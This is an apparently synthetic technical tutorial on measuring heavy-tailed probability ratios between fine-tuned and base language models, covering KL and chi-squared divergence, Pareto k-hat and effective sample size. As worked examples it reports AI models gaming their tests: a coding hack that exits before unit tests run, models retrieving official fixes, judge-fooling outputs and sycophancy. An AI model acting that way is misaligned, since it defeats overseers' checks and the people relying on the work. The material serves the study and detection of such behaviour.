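# Measuring heavy-tailed likelihood ratios between fine-tuned and base language models

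## Probability ratios between two models, and what a heavy tail is

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities add up to one. Developers first train a model to predict very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on something narrower, such as example answers to imitate, human preferences between answers, or scores from, for example, an automatic test. Fine-tuning moves probability from some answers to others. Dividing an answer's probability after fine-tuning by its probability before gives the factor by which its probability changed. Most answers' probabilities may change by a modest factor, while a few answers become thousands or millions of times more likely. Those few are important for understanding what the training did, and they make it harder to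 estimate one model's behaviour using texts from the other.

The base model, π0, is the model before the fine-tuning in question, and the tuned model, π, is the model after it. The base model may already have had some earlier tuning.

### The ratio for a whole text

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, including the probability of the marker that ends the text. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and take a four-token answer with made-up probabilities:

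| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.099 |
| (end of text) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| Whole answer | 0.04 | 0.144 | 3.60 | 1.281 |

The ratio for the whole answer, w, is 0.144 / 0.04 = 3.6. Its natural logarithm, the log-ratio, is 1.281, which is also the sum of the four entries above it. Taking logarithms turns a product of token ratios into a sum, which is much easier to handle for a text of a thousand tokens.

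Anyone who can read the token probabilities of both models can compute w for any given text. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, shows the calculation in a few lines of code that generate a text, score its tokens under both models, sum each set of log-probabilities and subtract. The distribution of w over all texts can't be computed this way because there are far too many texts to go through. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) makes this point about averages of the log-ratio. The usual remedy is to draw a sample.

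The same ratio serves as a weight. For any quantity f that depends on the text, such as whether the answer is correct,

average of f over the tuned model's texts = average of w · f over the base model's texts.

Importance sampling uses this identity to estimate properties of the tuned model from texts that the base model generated, and w is called the importance weight. But one text with a weight of 5,000 counts as much as 5,000 texts with a weight of 1.

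### Rewards, penalties and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers likelier. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a check that a program can run. Either can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty: a model trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual objective is to maximise

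average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over texts from the tuned model, and β sets the price of moving away from the base model. In practice the trainer often charges the penalty token by token, β times each token's log-ratio.

With the penalty in place, the best possible tuned model multiplies the base probability of each text by exp(reward / β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is large, the tuned model stays close to the base model, and as β shrinks, the probability concentrates on the texts with the highest reward.

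Many recent training recipes have no such penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3 among them, and argues that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The ratio w is still well defined for a model trained this way, but nothing in the objective keeps it small.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts rather than by improving the intended outcome. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a plain example. The task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another, and the code is marked incorrect if it fails a unit test. The hack is a function that ignores the lists and immediately exits the whole program with the success code, before any test can fail.

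A verifiable reward may be harder to exploit than a learned one and still not be safe. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, put frontier coding models in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model tried to recover it anyway, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this behavior to training environments that leaked answers, where the models learned the shortcut.

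### KL and chi-squared divergence

Two standard measures of how far the tuned model has moved are both averages of functions of w. Over texts from the base model, w itself always averages exactly 1, because weighting each text's base probability by w turns it into the tuned probability, and the tuned probabilities add up to 1. The measures are:

- KL divergence = average of log w over the tuned model's texts = average of w · log w over the base model's texts.
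- Chi-squared divergence = average of (w − 1)² over the base model's texts = average of w over the tuned model's texts, minus 1.

Since w has mean 1 under the base model, its variance under that model is the chi-squared divergence. *RL-PLUS* (2025) proves this for whole trajectories of two policies and notes that the variance can become extremely large when the policies differ.

The two measures can differ greatly for the same change. Suppose the base model writes the early-exit hack in one answer out of 10,000 and the tuned model writes it in half of its answers, while the relative probabilities among answers with the hack, and among answers without it, stay the same. Then w is 5,000 for every answer with the hack and about 0.5 for every other answer. The KL divergence is about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the chi-squared divergence is about 2,499. They differ so much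 because the KL divergence takes the logarithm of w before averaging, which reduces 5,000 to about 8.5, whereas the chi-squared divergence squares w, which raises it to 25 million.

The largest ratios account for nearly all of the variance but are the most likely to be missing from a sample. An analyst who draws 1,000 answers from this base model has about a 90% chance of drawing no hack. If that happens, every ratio in the sample is about 0.5, and the sample variance is zero.

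### Heavy tails and moments

The upper tail of a distribution covers its very large values, and it is heavy if the chance of such values falls slowly as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard broad definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive c, the chance of exceeding t, multiplied by exp(ct), goes to infinity as t grows. This means the tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

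In a power-law tail, which is a heavier special case, the chance that w exceeds t falls like t^(−1/k), up to a factor that varies very slowly. Some papers write the tail shape k as ξ or κ. Multiplying t by ten makes an exceedance 10,000 times rarer when k = 0.25, but only 100 times rarer when k = 0.5 and ten times rarer when k = 1.

The tail shape k determines which moments of w are finite. The m-th moment is the average of w^m, which equals the integral over t of m · t^(m−1) · P(w > t). For a power-law tail, the integrand behaves like t^(m−1−1/k) at large t, so the integral converges only if k is below 1/m. The mean is therefore finite only when k is below 1, and the variance only when k is below 1/2. Cho and Xu (2026), in *Ordered Policy Optimization*, apply the same rule to probability ratios between successive policies in reinforcement learning, and treat k below 1/2 as the region where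 a weighted average has finite variance.

The ratio w has mean 1 over base texts, so its true tail shape k cannot exceed 1 there. An estimate above 1 can only describe the range that the sample covered. The chi-squared divergence of a power-law tail is finite only when k is below 1/2, but the KL divergence is finite for any k below 1, since w · log w grows only slightly faster than w. A tail with k = 0.7 can therefore have a small KL divergence and an infinite chi-squared divergence, and someone who watches only the KL curve during training would miss the heavy tail.

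The ratio of two exponential distributions can follow a power law. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) use such a pair as a test case in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, the source of the usual method for estimating k from a sample. The target has rate 1, and the samples come from a distribution with a higher rate θ, which produces large values less often. The ratio of the target density to the sampling density at a point x is exp((θ − 1)x) / θ, which grows exponentially in x, while the chance of drawing a value above x falls as exp(−θx). Together these give an exact power law with k = 1 − 1/θ, so k is 0.5 at θ = 2 and 0.9 at θ = 10.

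A large change doesn't always produce a troublesome tail, either. Cho and Xu construct a control problem in which most ratios fall outside 0.8 to 1.2, a fixed range like the one the training method PPO uses to limit updates. The weighted average is still reliable because extreme ratios are too rare to dominate it.

### A log-normal looks like a power law for a while

The log-ratio, log w, of a long text is a sum of one term per token, and sums of many comparable, weakly dependent terms tend towards a normal distribution. If log w is normal, then w is log-normal. The log-normal is therefore a natural first guess for long answers, but it may be wrong because a few tokens may contribute most of the sum.

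A log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed in the broad sense, but all its moments are finite. If w is log-normal and log w has variance s² over base texts, then log w must have mean −s²/2 for w to average 1. The m-th moment of w is then exp(m(m − 1)s²/2). The KL divergence is s²/2 and the chi-squared divergence is exp(s²) − 1.

Finite does not mean small. For s = 3 the KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 8,100. Half of all base texts have a ratio below 0.011. The tail of this distribution also resembles a power law over any limited stretch:

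| As t goes from | P(w > t) falls by a factor of about | Power law with the same fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 490 | k = 0.74 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 4,700 | k = 0.54 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 47,000 | k = 0.43 |

A true power law would have the same k in every row. For the log-normal, the matching k keeps shrinking toward zero. But a sample of 4,000 base texts would contain about five ratios above 100 and would have roughly a 1% chance of containing any above 10,000. The analyst would almost certainly have no data from the rows where the difference is clear, and would have good reason to report a heavy power-law tail for a distribution whose moments are all finite.

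### The sense in which a bounded ratio can be heavy-tailed

Strictly speaking, w cannot have a power-law tail. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the KL divergence would be infinite if the tuned model gave positive probability to a text that has zero probability under the base model. Standard language models avoid this because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero. With a finite vocabulary and a limit on length, there are only finitely many texts, each with positive base probability, so w has a largest value and all its moments are finite.

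The bound doesn't help in practice. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. A tuned model that always produced that sequence would give it a ratio of nearly 10^582. No sample will ever come near a bound that high. Vehtari and colleagues note that, in general, a bound can be so high and the variance so large that a weighted estimate behaves like one with infinite variance.

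"Heavy-tailed" therefore has to mean that a heavy-tailed distribution describes the ratios well over the observable range. Kwa and colleagues use a similar convention for rewards, which face the same objection. Under this definition, an estimate of k describes a sample of a certain size, and a larger sample from the same two models may well give a different estimate.

### Exploited reward, or only a changed model?

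A heavy tail does not by itself show reward hacking, because the definition of w does not include the reward. Reward hacking can make w very large, as when a hacked model often writes the early-exit function and the base model almost never does. But a model tuned by honest imitation to answer every question in Welsh would also produce texts that its base model almost never wrote, and the two exponential distributions give a tail shape of 0.9 without involving any reward.

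Training may also exploit a flawed reward without producing a heavy tail in w. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model validate nearly anything a user said and which OpenAI withdrew within days. Base models already write some flattery, so this kind of fault could plausibly consist of modest probability increases spread over a great many answers, with no extreme ratios. It remains unclear whether a heavy tail in w shows that training exploited a flawed reward or only that the model changed.

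## The Pareto k-hat diagnostic from Bayesian computation

Vehtari and colleagues developed k-hat for Bayesian statistics, where analysts can often compute a target distribution's density but can't easily sample from it. They instead draw samples from a simpler distribution and use importance sampling. For two language models, the base model is the simpler distribution and the tuned model is the target. Unlike those Bayesian targets, a tuned model is as easy to sample as its base, so an analyst can draw texts from either.

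### When a few weights dominate

Suppose an analyst draws S texts from the base model and computes their ratios w₁ to w_S. The usual estimate of the tuned model's average of f is

(w₁f₁ + … + w_S f_S) / (w₁ + … + w_S).

Statisticians call this self-normalised importance sampling because it divides by the total weight rather than by S. It has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/S, and it works even when we know the ratios only up to a constant factor.

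Now suppose that one text out of 10,000 has a weight of 5,000 and the others average 0.5, so that one text carries half of the total weight. If f records whether an answer is correct, the estimate changes by 50 percentage points depending on whether this one answer is correct. A fresh sample of 10,000 might contain no such text, or two, and would give a very different estimate.

An older remedy, which Ionides proposed in 2008, caps every weight at √S times the average weight, or 100 times the average for 10,000 texts. The capped estimate has finite variance whenever the weights have a finite mean, but it is biased because the cap cuts very different weights to the same value. It can also fail when one weight is enormous, because that weight raises the cap by raising the average, and other large weights then fall below it.

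### Pareto smoothing, step by step

Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest importance weights and replaces them with values from the fitted distribution. The estimate of the distribution's shape parameter is called k-hat.

The procedure first sorts the S ratios and takes the M largest as the tail, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S, rounded down. For S = 10,000, S/5 is 2,000 and 3√S is 300, so M = 300 and the tail is the top 3% of the sample. The threshold u is the largest ratio outside the tail, which here is the 9,700th from the bottom. When S exceeds 225, 3√S is the smaller value, so as the sample grows, the tail contains more texts but a smaller share of the sample. Both are necessary for the estimate to converge to the true shape.

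Next comes the fit. The generalized Pareto distribution has density

p(y) = (1/σ) · (1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1) for y above u,

and the chance of exceeding t is (1 + k(t − u)/σ)^(−1/k). The scale σ says how spread out the tail is. For large t, the chance falls like t^(−1/k), so k is the tail shape of the previous section. At k = 0 the density becomes the exponential (1/σ) · exp(−(y − u)/σ). (The journal version of Vehtari and colleagues' paper omits the minus sign in that case. Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026), in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, print it correctly.) When k is negative, the distribution stops at a largest possible value, u − σ/k.

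Theorems from the 1970s justify this choice of curve. For most continuous textbook distributions, the part above a threshold approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Nobody can check whether this holds for the ratios of two language models, whose texts are discrete. Vehtari and colleagues also offer a weaker interpretation that is safer for language models, in which k-hat means that the sample can't be statistically distinguished from one of the same size with that tail shape.

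To fit the curve, PSIS uses a method that Zhang and Stephens published in 2009. Write x₁ to x_M for the amounts by which the M largest ratios exceed u, and let b = k/σ. For any fixed b, the value of k that makes the data most likely has a simple formula:

k = average of log(1 + b·xᵢ).

So only b must be estimated. The method takes a set of candidate values of b, weights each by how likely it makes the data, averages them, and puts the average into the formula to get k. Vehtari and colleagues compared the results with a full Bayesian fit and found no practical difference.

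The last part of the calculation pulls the estimate slightly towards 0.5, as if ten extra observations had pointed there:

k-hat = (M·k + 10 · 0.5) / (M + 10).

With M = 300 this barely matters, since 0.80 becomes 0.79, but with 100 texts M is only 20 and 0.80 becomes 0.70. Even with 300 tail points, the estimate is noisy. The standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate of k is about (1 + k)/√M, or 0.1 at k = 0.7, so a single sample of 10,000 texts can't reliably separate 0.65 from 0.75.

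Someone who only wants to know the tail shape can stop here. To get a steadier weighted estimate, PSIS goes on to replace the M largest weights. The z-th smallest of them becomes

u + (σ/k) · ((1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1),

which is roughly where the z-th of M draws from the fitted curve would be expected to fall. With M = 300 and k = 0.7, the weight in the middle of the tail becomes u + 0.9σ and the largest becomes u + 124σ. No new weight may exceed the largest original one, and the 9,700 weights below the tail stay as they were.

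Vehtari and colleagues tested this on the pair of exponential distributions from the previous section, with six sampling rates and 1,000 simulations. PSIS always had a smaller error than the raw weights. Capping the weights did slightly better than PSIS only when k was near 0.5 and the sample size was intermediate.

### The cut-offs at 0.5, 0.7 and 1

When k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the central limit theorem applies, so the error of the weighted estimate falls like 1/√S and halving it takes four times as many texts. Above 0.5, the error falls more slowly, like S^(k−1), and halving it takes 2^(1/(1−k)) times as many texts. At k = 0.7 that is about ten times as many. *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* (Vehtari, 2022) gives the same figure. As k approaches 1, the exponent goes to zero and sampling more texts stops reducing the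 error.

The reason for the 0.7 cut-off is less obvious, because nothing about the moments changes there. Smoothing replaces the largest weights, which keeps the variance finite even when k is above 0.5 but biases the estimate. The usual standard error is computed from the variance alone, so it is about right while variance is the larger part of the error, and too small once k exceeds about 0.7 and the bias becomes larger.

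Vehtari and colleagues checked this on real data by modelling the levels of 105 proteins in breast tumours. They used PSIS to approximate each model's predictions with one observation left out, then refitted the models to get the exact answers. The standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 but not above it.

The published version of the paper turns the convergence rate into a minimum sample size. Setting the error S^(k−1) to 10% gives

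S = 10^(1/(1−k)).

A companion formula puts the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative, at S / 10^(k/(1−k)).

| k | Extra texts needed to halve the error | Minimum S | Effective sample size from 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 6 times | 320 | 320 |
| 0.7 | 10 times | 2,200 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 | 1 |
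| 0.9 | 1,000 times | 10 billion | below 1 |

Vehtari and colleagues intend both formulas as guides to the order of magnitude. The formulas are also lenient, because at the minimum S the companion formula always gives an effective sample size of exactly 10, which is very small. The minimum is better understood as the sample size below which a weighted estimate is hardly worth computing.

Solving the same rule for k gives the largest acceptable k-hat for a sample of size S, 1 − 1/log₁₀(S). This is 0.5 for 100 texts, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.75 for 10,000. Because of the bias, the current algorithm caps this limit at 0.7, and it warns the user when k-hat exceeds the limit. In an earlier preprint, Vehtari and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for every sample size, so a k-hat of 0.6 from 100 texts would not have triggered the warning it does now. The documentation for a Julia version of PSIS, hosted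 by JuliaHub, uses fixed bands: good up to 0.5, okay up to 0.7, bad up to 1 and very bad above 1. The Julia version reports no effective sample size when k-hat is above 0.7.

A k-hat above 1 needs careful interpretation, because the true k on base texts can't exceed 1. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) gives a recent example. It studies a method in which a language model writes candidate statistical models as programs, and importance sampling then scores how well each fits the data. Two programs that encode the same model should get the same score. In the main test case, two such programs had k-hats of 0.64 and 0.90, and their scores differed by 1.81 nats. Raising the number of draws per score from 1 to 2,000 only narrowed the gap to 0.79 nats. In a larger version of the problem, the worse program had a k-hat of 1.02. Xu notes that the true mean of the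 weights is still finite there, and takes the 1.02 as a sign that neither importance sampling nor the diagnostic is reliable.

### The link to Rényi divergence

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, connect k to a family of distances between distributions. They used k-hat to judge variational inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with the closest member of some simpler family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

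D_α(π ‖ π0) = log(average of w^α over the base model's texts) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + chi-squared divergence) at α = 2. It never decreases as α grows, because higher orders give more influence to the largest ratios. It therefore changes from finite to infinite at a single order, and k is 1 divided by that order. For k = 0.7 that order is about 1.43, so the KL divergence is finite but the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

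Under this definition, k depends only on the order at which the divergence becomes infinite, not on its size at lower orders. For the log-normal ratio of the previous section, D_α is α·s²/2, which is finite at every order, so k is zero however large s is. It is also zero for any two language models with a limit on text length, because their ratios are bounded.

Yao and colleagues also note that multiplying every ratio by a constant doesn't change k-hat, because the threshold u and the scale σ absorb the constant. This is essential in Bayesian work, where the target density is usually known only up to a constant. For language models it is merely convenient. An analyst whose log-ratios run into the hundreds can subtract the largest from all of them before taking exponentials, which keeps the numbers within the computer's range. But k-hat therefore can't show whether the ratios average 1, as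 they should, or 0.01.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size, or ESS, is the older and more common diagnostic. The usual formula is

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size (ESS) equals S when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one of them dominates. Tan and colleagues explain that it estimates S / (1 + chi-squared divergence). ESS therefore depends on how much the weights vary overall, while k-hat depends only on the shape of the distribution of the M largest weights.

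The ESS can be low even when the ratios have no heavy tail, which is what k-hat measures. Suppose one in seven of the base model's answers is in French, and fine-tuning makes the model answer only in French without changing anything else. Then w is 7 for the French answers and essentially zero for the rest. The ESS is one seventh of the sample, but the ratios have no heavy tail because none exceeds 7.

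Tan and colleagues used simulations to look for a relation between ESS and k-hat. They moved a standard normal distribution gradually towards three different targets: one with a shifted mean, one much narrower and one wider. For each target they ran 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 draws each, and recorded ESS at every value of k-hat between 0 and 1. No single curve fitted all three cases. When the target was narrower, steps small enough to keep ESS near 90% of the sample size gave a negative k-hat, because the ratios of a narrow normal to a wide one have an upper limit. A k-hat of 0.7 usually came with a small ESS.

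ESS also estimates a variance from the same weights whose variance is in doubt. Vehtari and colleagues list how many moments of w various estimates need. Estimating the total weight with finite variance takes two moments, so k must be below 0.5. Estimating the chi-squared divergence takes four, because it involves the squares of w, so k must be below 0.25. Pareto smoothing relaxes these limits to about 0.7 and 0.36. When k is between 0.36 and 0.7, a smoothed estimate of an ordinary average may therefore be usable while the ESS used to check it is not. Chatterjee and Diaconis warned in 2018 against diagnostics that are themselves importance sampling estimates, and Vehtari and colleagues present k-hat as a diagnostic that does not rely on such an estimate.

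Still, k-hat doesn't make ESS redundant. In Xu's test case, the program with a k-hat of 0.90 had an ESS of at most 0.012% of the draws, and the one with a k-hat of 0.64 had 3% to 7%. Either measure would be about as useful for choosing between the two programs. In the French example, only ESS would reveal the loss of information.

### Texts from the base model or from the tuned model

So far the texts have come from the base model. If an analyst draws them from the tuned model instead and computes the same ratio w for each one, the tail will be heavier. The tuned model generates each text w times as often as the base model does, so high-ratio texts appear more often in the sample.

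To see how much heavier, take a power-law tail under the base model, P₀(w > t) = t^(−1/k) for large t. The tuned model's chance of producing a text with a ratio above t is the base model's average of w over just those texts. Integrating gives

P_π(w > t) = t · P₀(w > t) + ∫ from t to ∞ of P₀(w > s) ds = t^(1 − 1/k) / (1 − k).

The exponent 1 − 1/k equals −(1 − k)/k, and a tail with shape k′ has exponent −1/k′. Therefore

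k′ = k / (1 − k).

A tail shape of 0.3 on base texts becomes 0.43 on tuned texts, 0.5 becomes 1, and 0.7 becomes 2.33. The formula holds for the pair of exponential distributions. On draws from the distribution with rate θ, the tail shape is 1 − 1/θ. On draws from the target, the chance of exceeding x falls like exp(−x) while the ratio grows like exp((θ − 1)x), so the tail shape is θ − 1. At θ = 10, the two tail shapes are 0.9 and 9.

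The limit at 1 also no longer applies to k′. The ratio averages 1 over base texts, but over tuned texts it averages 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which may be infinite. The divergence becomes infinite when k reaches 0.5, or equivalently when k′ reaches 1. A published k-hat is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model generated the texts. A value of 0.7 is barely usable if the base model generated them, but if the tuned model did, it corresponds to 0.41 on base texts, which is comfortably within the usable range.

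The conversion holds for a true power law but not for a log-normal. If log w is normal with variance s² over base texts, it is also normal with variance s² over tuned texts, but its mean is higher by s². This shift is equivalent to multiplying every ratio by exp(s²), which leaves k-hat unchanged. Samples of the same size from the two models should therefore give the same k-hat, apart from noise. Computing k-hat on both samples takes little compute and tests which distribution fits better. With 10,000 texts from each model, a standard error of about 0.1 is small enough to distinguish a power-law pair such as 0.5 and 1.0 from a log-normal pair such as 0.7 and 0.7.

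Tuned texts also allow the chi-squared divergence to be estimated with finite variance at higher values of k. The average of w over tuned texts, minus 1, has finite variance when k is below 1/3, whereas the estimate from base texts requires k below 1/4.

### The inverse ratio

Some analysts draw texts from the tuned model and look at 1/w, the base probability divided by the tuned probability. This is the correct importance weight for estimating properties of the base model from the tuned model's texts. It averages 1 over those texts, and its true k can't exceed 1 either. But its upper tail comes from the texts whose probability fine-tuning reduced the most.

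The tails of w and 1/w can be entirely different. In the earlier example, the base model writes a test-evading hack in one answer out of 10,000 and the tuned model writes one in half of its answers. The inverse ratio 1/w is about 2 for ordinary answers and 0.0002 for hacks. The ESS is therefore about half of the sample, and an analyst who looked only at 1/w would conclude that the two models overlap well. That conclusion is right for estimating the base model's behaviour, but it does not apply to w, which is 5,000 for half of the tuned model's answers.

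Suppose instead that the base model insults the user in 5% of its answers, and that fine-tuning reduces this to one in a million. Then 1/w is 50,000 for an insult, while w never rises much above 1. A heavy tail in 1/w would here show that training had worked. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned to exploit should look at w.

### Regions the sample missed

Every diagnostic computed from base texts shares a limitation: texts that the base model hardly ever writes are hardly ever in the sample. Return to the hack, and make the example a little more realistic by letting the ratios of ordinary answers vary. Say they average 0.5 and are log-normal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the log-ratio, so that 95% of them lie between 0.26 and 0.87. An analyst who draws 10,000 base texts expects one hack among them, and gets one of the following in about nine cases out of ten:

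| Hacks in the sample | Probability | Average w | ESS | Share of the largest weight | k-hat, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.5 | 9,100 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0 | 4 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 33% | 0.6 |

When the sample contains no hacks, ESS and k-hat both look excellent, but they are computed only from the ordinary answers. An importance-weighted estimate of how often the tuned model hacks would be exactly zero, with a standard error of zero, although the true rate is 50%.

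In the sample with one hack, ESS falls to 4, as it should. But k-hat is only about 0.4, which the software labels good, because a single extreme value among 300 has a limited effect on the fitted shape. PSIS then replaces the hack's weight of 5,000 with about 3.4, the largest weight on the fitted curve, and the estimated rate of hacking drops from 50% to less than 0.1%. The method treats an isolated large weight as noise in a smooth tail, but this weight represented half of the tuned model's output.

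Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing a discrete distribution constructed by Chatterjee and Diaconis whose tail looks thin in small samples but is thick. They call such examples artificial and report encountering them in their simulations and applications only at very small sample sizes. That experience comes mostly from Bayesian models with smooth densities, where the ratios range continuously from moderate to large. In a language model, a hack can be a separate cluster of texts with large ratios and no intermediate ones, so there is less reason to expect such cases to be rare.

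The KL divergence is no better a guide to how many texts are enough. Several authors have proved, under certain assumptions, that importance sampling with unsmoothed weights needs about exp(KL) draws. The KL divergence in this example is 3.9 nats, which would mean about 50 texts. But this result requires the log-ratio to stay close to its average over the tuned model's texts, and here it is 8.5 for half of them and about −0.7 for the other half. The analyst would need about 30,000 base texts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one hack.

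Checking whether w averages 1 does work when the sample contains no hack. In the first row of the table the average is 0.5, because the ordinary answers make up only half of what the tuned model writes. When a sample misses a region entirely, the average is close to the tuned model's probability of writing something outside that region, so an average of 0.5 suggests that the sample misses about half of the tuned model's output. Bayesian analysts can rarely use this check because they don't know the constant that would make the ratios average 1. Language models give normalised probabilities, so here the check takes no extra work, provided that the analyst averages the raw ratios before any rescaling.

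An average somewhat below 1 is normal for a heavy tail, even a smooth one. For the log-normal with s = 3, the largest ratio among 4,000 base texts is typically about 400, and texts with ratios up to 400 account for only about 70% of the tuned model's probability, so a typical sample average would be near 0.7. An average far below 0.7, together with a low k-hat, is strong evidence of a missed region. An average near 1 is much weaker evidence of safety, because the sample with one hack averages 1.0 only because of a single text.

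Sampling from the tuned model avoids the difficulty in this example. About 500 of 1,000 sampled texts would contain the hack, and the analyst could compute that each of those texts is 5,000 times more likely under the tuned model than under the base model.

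## How the tail of the reward shapes the tail of the ratio

When training succeeds completely, the tuned model follows the exponential formula for the best model under a KL penalty. We can then work out the distribution of w from β and the distribution of the reward over the base model's texts.

### The ratio at the optimum

Write r for the reward and Z for the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's texts, and let π* = π0 · exp(r/β) / Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that π* is the best tuned model. For any text, log(π*/π0) = r/β − log Z. Putting this into the objective gives, for every tuned model π,

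average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · log Z is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. The proof requires Z to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is if there are finitely many texts or if the reward has an upper limit.

At the optimum, then, w = exp(r/β) / Z, and the log-ratio is r/β minus a constant. The chance of a large ratio is

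P₀(w > t) = P₀(r > β · log(tZ)).

A rise of only 2.3β in the reward makes w ten times larger, so a reward with ordinary tails can produce a ratio with very heavy tails.

### Bounded rewards

If the reward lies between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1 and w can't exceed exp(R/β).

The ratio can still be large, for example when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) gives the constant for this case as Z = 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1), where p is the base model's pass rate on the prompt. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, w is about 957 for correct answers and 0.04 for the rest, and the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 96%. As β shrinks, w for a correct answer approaches 1/p. This reward is entirely accurate, so the large ratio only means that the model has learned to solve a hard problem.

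*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a faulty reward. The base model writes a bad output with small probability ε. The true score is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the automatic judge gives bad outputs a positive score γ. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the judge's mean squared error on the base model's texts is only 0.004. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal model writes bad outputs 96% of the time, with w about 957 for each. These numbers are the same as before because the calculation is the same, so the distribution of w can't show whether a model learned to solve the problem or to fool the judge.

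In both examples w is large because the rewarded texts were rare. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) isolates this effect by fixing the base model and the reward range and changing only which outputs receive high rewards. The KL divergence from the base model is small when the high-reward outputs were already likely and large when they were rare.

Pooling many prompts can give the ratio a power-law tail even when the reward is correct and bounded. Suppose that pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts and that β is very small. A correct answer to a prompt with pass rate p has w = 1/p, and the base model writes one with probability p. The chance that w exceeds t is then the integral of p from 0 to 1/t, which is 1/(2t²). This is a power law with k = 0.5, and it continues until t approaches exp(1/β), or about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If very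 hard prompts are more common than in an even spread, k is higher and can approach 1.

### Gaussian rewards

Learned reward models usually have no upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out that their last layer is typically linear, so the score is unbounded by construction. The simplest unbounded case is a reward that is normal over the base model's texts, with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

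log w = (r − m)/β − s²/(2β²),

which is also normal, with standard deviation s/β. The ratio is log-normal, its true k is zero, and the KL divergence is s²/(2β²). Tuning raises the average reward by s²/β, which equals s · √(2 · KL). Mroueh proves that no tuned model can gain more than this at the same KL divergence if the reward's tails are no heavier than Gaussian.

The earlier log-normal example, which looked like a power law in a finite sample, corresponds to s/β = 3. With 10,000 base texts, k-hat would be roughly 0.25 when s/β is 1, 0.6 when it is 2, and 1 when it is 3.

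The Gaussian case seems realistic for ordinary answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that, across several models and prompts, the main body of the reward distribution is often skewed but the upper tail closely follows a Gaussian. That evidence covers only scores that turn up in a sample. At s/β = 3, the tuned model's average reward is three standard deviations above the base average, a level that about one base answer in 740 exceeds. At s/β = 6, only about one in a billion does, so a sample of ordinary answers can't show the shape of the tail there.

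### Exponential rewards and heavier ones

Suppose instead that the chance of a reward above x falls like exp(−λx), where λ is the rate. Putting this into the formula for P₀(w > t) gives

P₀(w > t) = (tZ)^(−λβ),

a power law with

k = 1/(λβ).

Halving β doubles k. For an exactly exponential reward, the tuned model's rewards are exponential too, with the lower rate λ − 1/β. This is the pair of exponential distributions that Vehtari and colleagues used to test Pareto smoothing. The following table takes λ = 1, so the base model's average reward is 1:

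| β | k | Average reward after tuning | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.31 | infinite |
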